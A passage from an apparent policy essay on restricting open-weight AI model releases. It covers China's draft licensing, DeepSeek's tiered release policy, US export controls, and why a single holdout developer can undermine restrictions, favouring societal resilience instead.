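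A spokesperson for the ministry said it wanted to prevent non-state groups and other malicious users from attacking critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government plans simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. Colville says it is unclear whether the licences will give the state real control or only add paperwork. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, also from October, describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights.

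Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it warned organizations about flaws in their systems, which gave them a chance to fix the flaws before the model was available. The founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data is a good compromise, but that no method can remove all the risk.

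On 3 December, DeepSeek announced conditions for publishing its future models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors in July that even the most powerful models would be open, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* (2026). The new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek will assign a model to one of three levels:

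| Level | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight models | Standard checks |
| L2 | As good as the best open-weight models, but behind the best closed ones | Further assessment and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | As good as the best closed models | A documented margin of safety |

DeepSeek will test models as a downloader would run them, without the filters that protect its online service. It will also decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. So far it has not withheld any model under the policy. DeepSeek also judges its own margin of safety, and Chinese developers have rarely shown outsiders the evidence for such judgements. The research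 firm SemiAnalysis found in October that nine leading Chinese companies had published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models.

### American policy

The United States has acted quickly against closed models but has few powers over open ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government had removed the controls by 9 July (FDD, *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector*, 2026).

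The order may have encouraged the spread of open models. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a new model as free of the risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open weights to "control their fate", according to an article in Lawfare. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), thought much of the world would now be more inclined towards Chinese open-weight models. Gomes predicts this kind of displacement.

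According to Cheung and Wang, American law currently offers no tools for regulating already-published weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk if the government applies them at the right points. They have less effect on a foreign company's reasons for publishing. Another Lawfare article observes that while American officials debated penalties, Chinese cities were competing to reward AI developers, for example with vouchers for computing power. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that if the United States penalized open models at home, other countries would take the lead in them.

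### Whether one holdout is enough

How long restrictions on release delay public access to a capability depends on the best model that somebody still publishes. Suppose five companies publish their weights, and their models lag behind the best closed ones by 5, 6, 8, 12 and 18 months. If the four most advanced companies stop, the delay grows from 5 months to 18. If only the most advanced company continues, the delay stays at 5 months. A single holdout can defeat the restrictions, but only if its models are close to the frontier. It would also have a strong reason to keep publishing, because it would gain the customers who still wanted to download a model.

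A holdout could also weaken other companies' rules. DeepSeek's first two levels depend on how a model compares with the best open-weight ones. If a rival published something better, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 and need fewer checks, although it would be no less dangerous. The third level is relative too, so a model that can help build a weapon might be at L3 today but drop to L2 in six months if closed models had improved by then. Relative levels make sense for dangers that depend on staying ahead of defenders, but much less for a biological weapon.

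China's limit of two trillion parameters becomes less effective over time because developers keep getting the same ability from smaller models. A model that needs a licence this year may have an equally capable successor next year that doesn't. The top-ten condition would catch some of these smaller models, but only while they were still among the best.

Few developers would have to agree at present, because a small number of American and Chinese companies make nearly all the models near the frontier. Both governments have also shown that they are willing to act against dangerous cyber abilities. But more developers may have to agree later. Even at the slow rate of progress in the earlier calculation, the cost of matching a $100 million training run falls to $1 million in about three and a half years. An agreement among ten companies could then fail because of an eleventh that didn't exist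 when they signed it. Similarly, Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once innovation has spread around the world.

Countries that refuse to cooperate would weaken the other strategies to different degrees. If a government waits for an incident and then bans open weights, foreign developers can still publish theirs. The surveillance Bostrom describes fails if one country refuses to take part and attackers can work there. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects with sabotage. Such threats might deter a government that was building such a model, but they would be useless after somebody had published the weights.

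The main advantage of resilience over the alternatives is that it doesn't require developers to agree. A developer that refuses to cooperate can shorten the time available to prepare, but it can't undo a software repair or remove a stockpile of masks. The lost time matters most where defences are slowest to build. If a model that is good at hacking comes out six months early, software companies can still rush out fixes, but nobody has yet developed, tested and delivered a vaccine to the whole world in close to six months.
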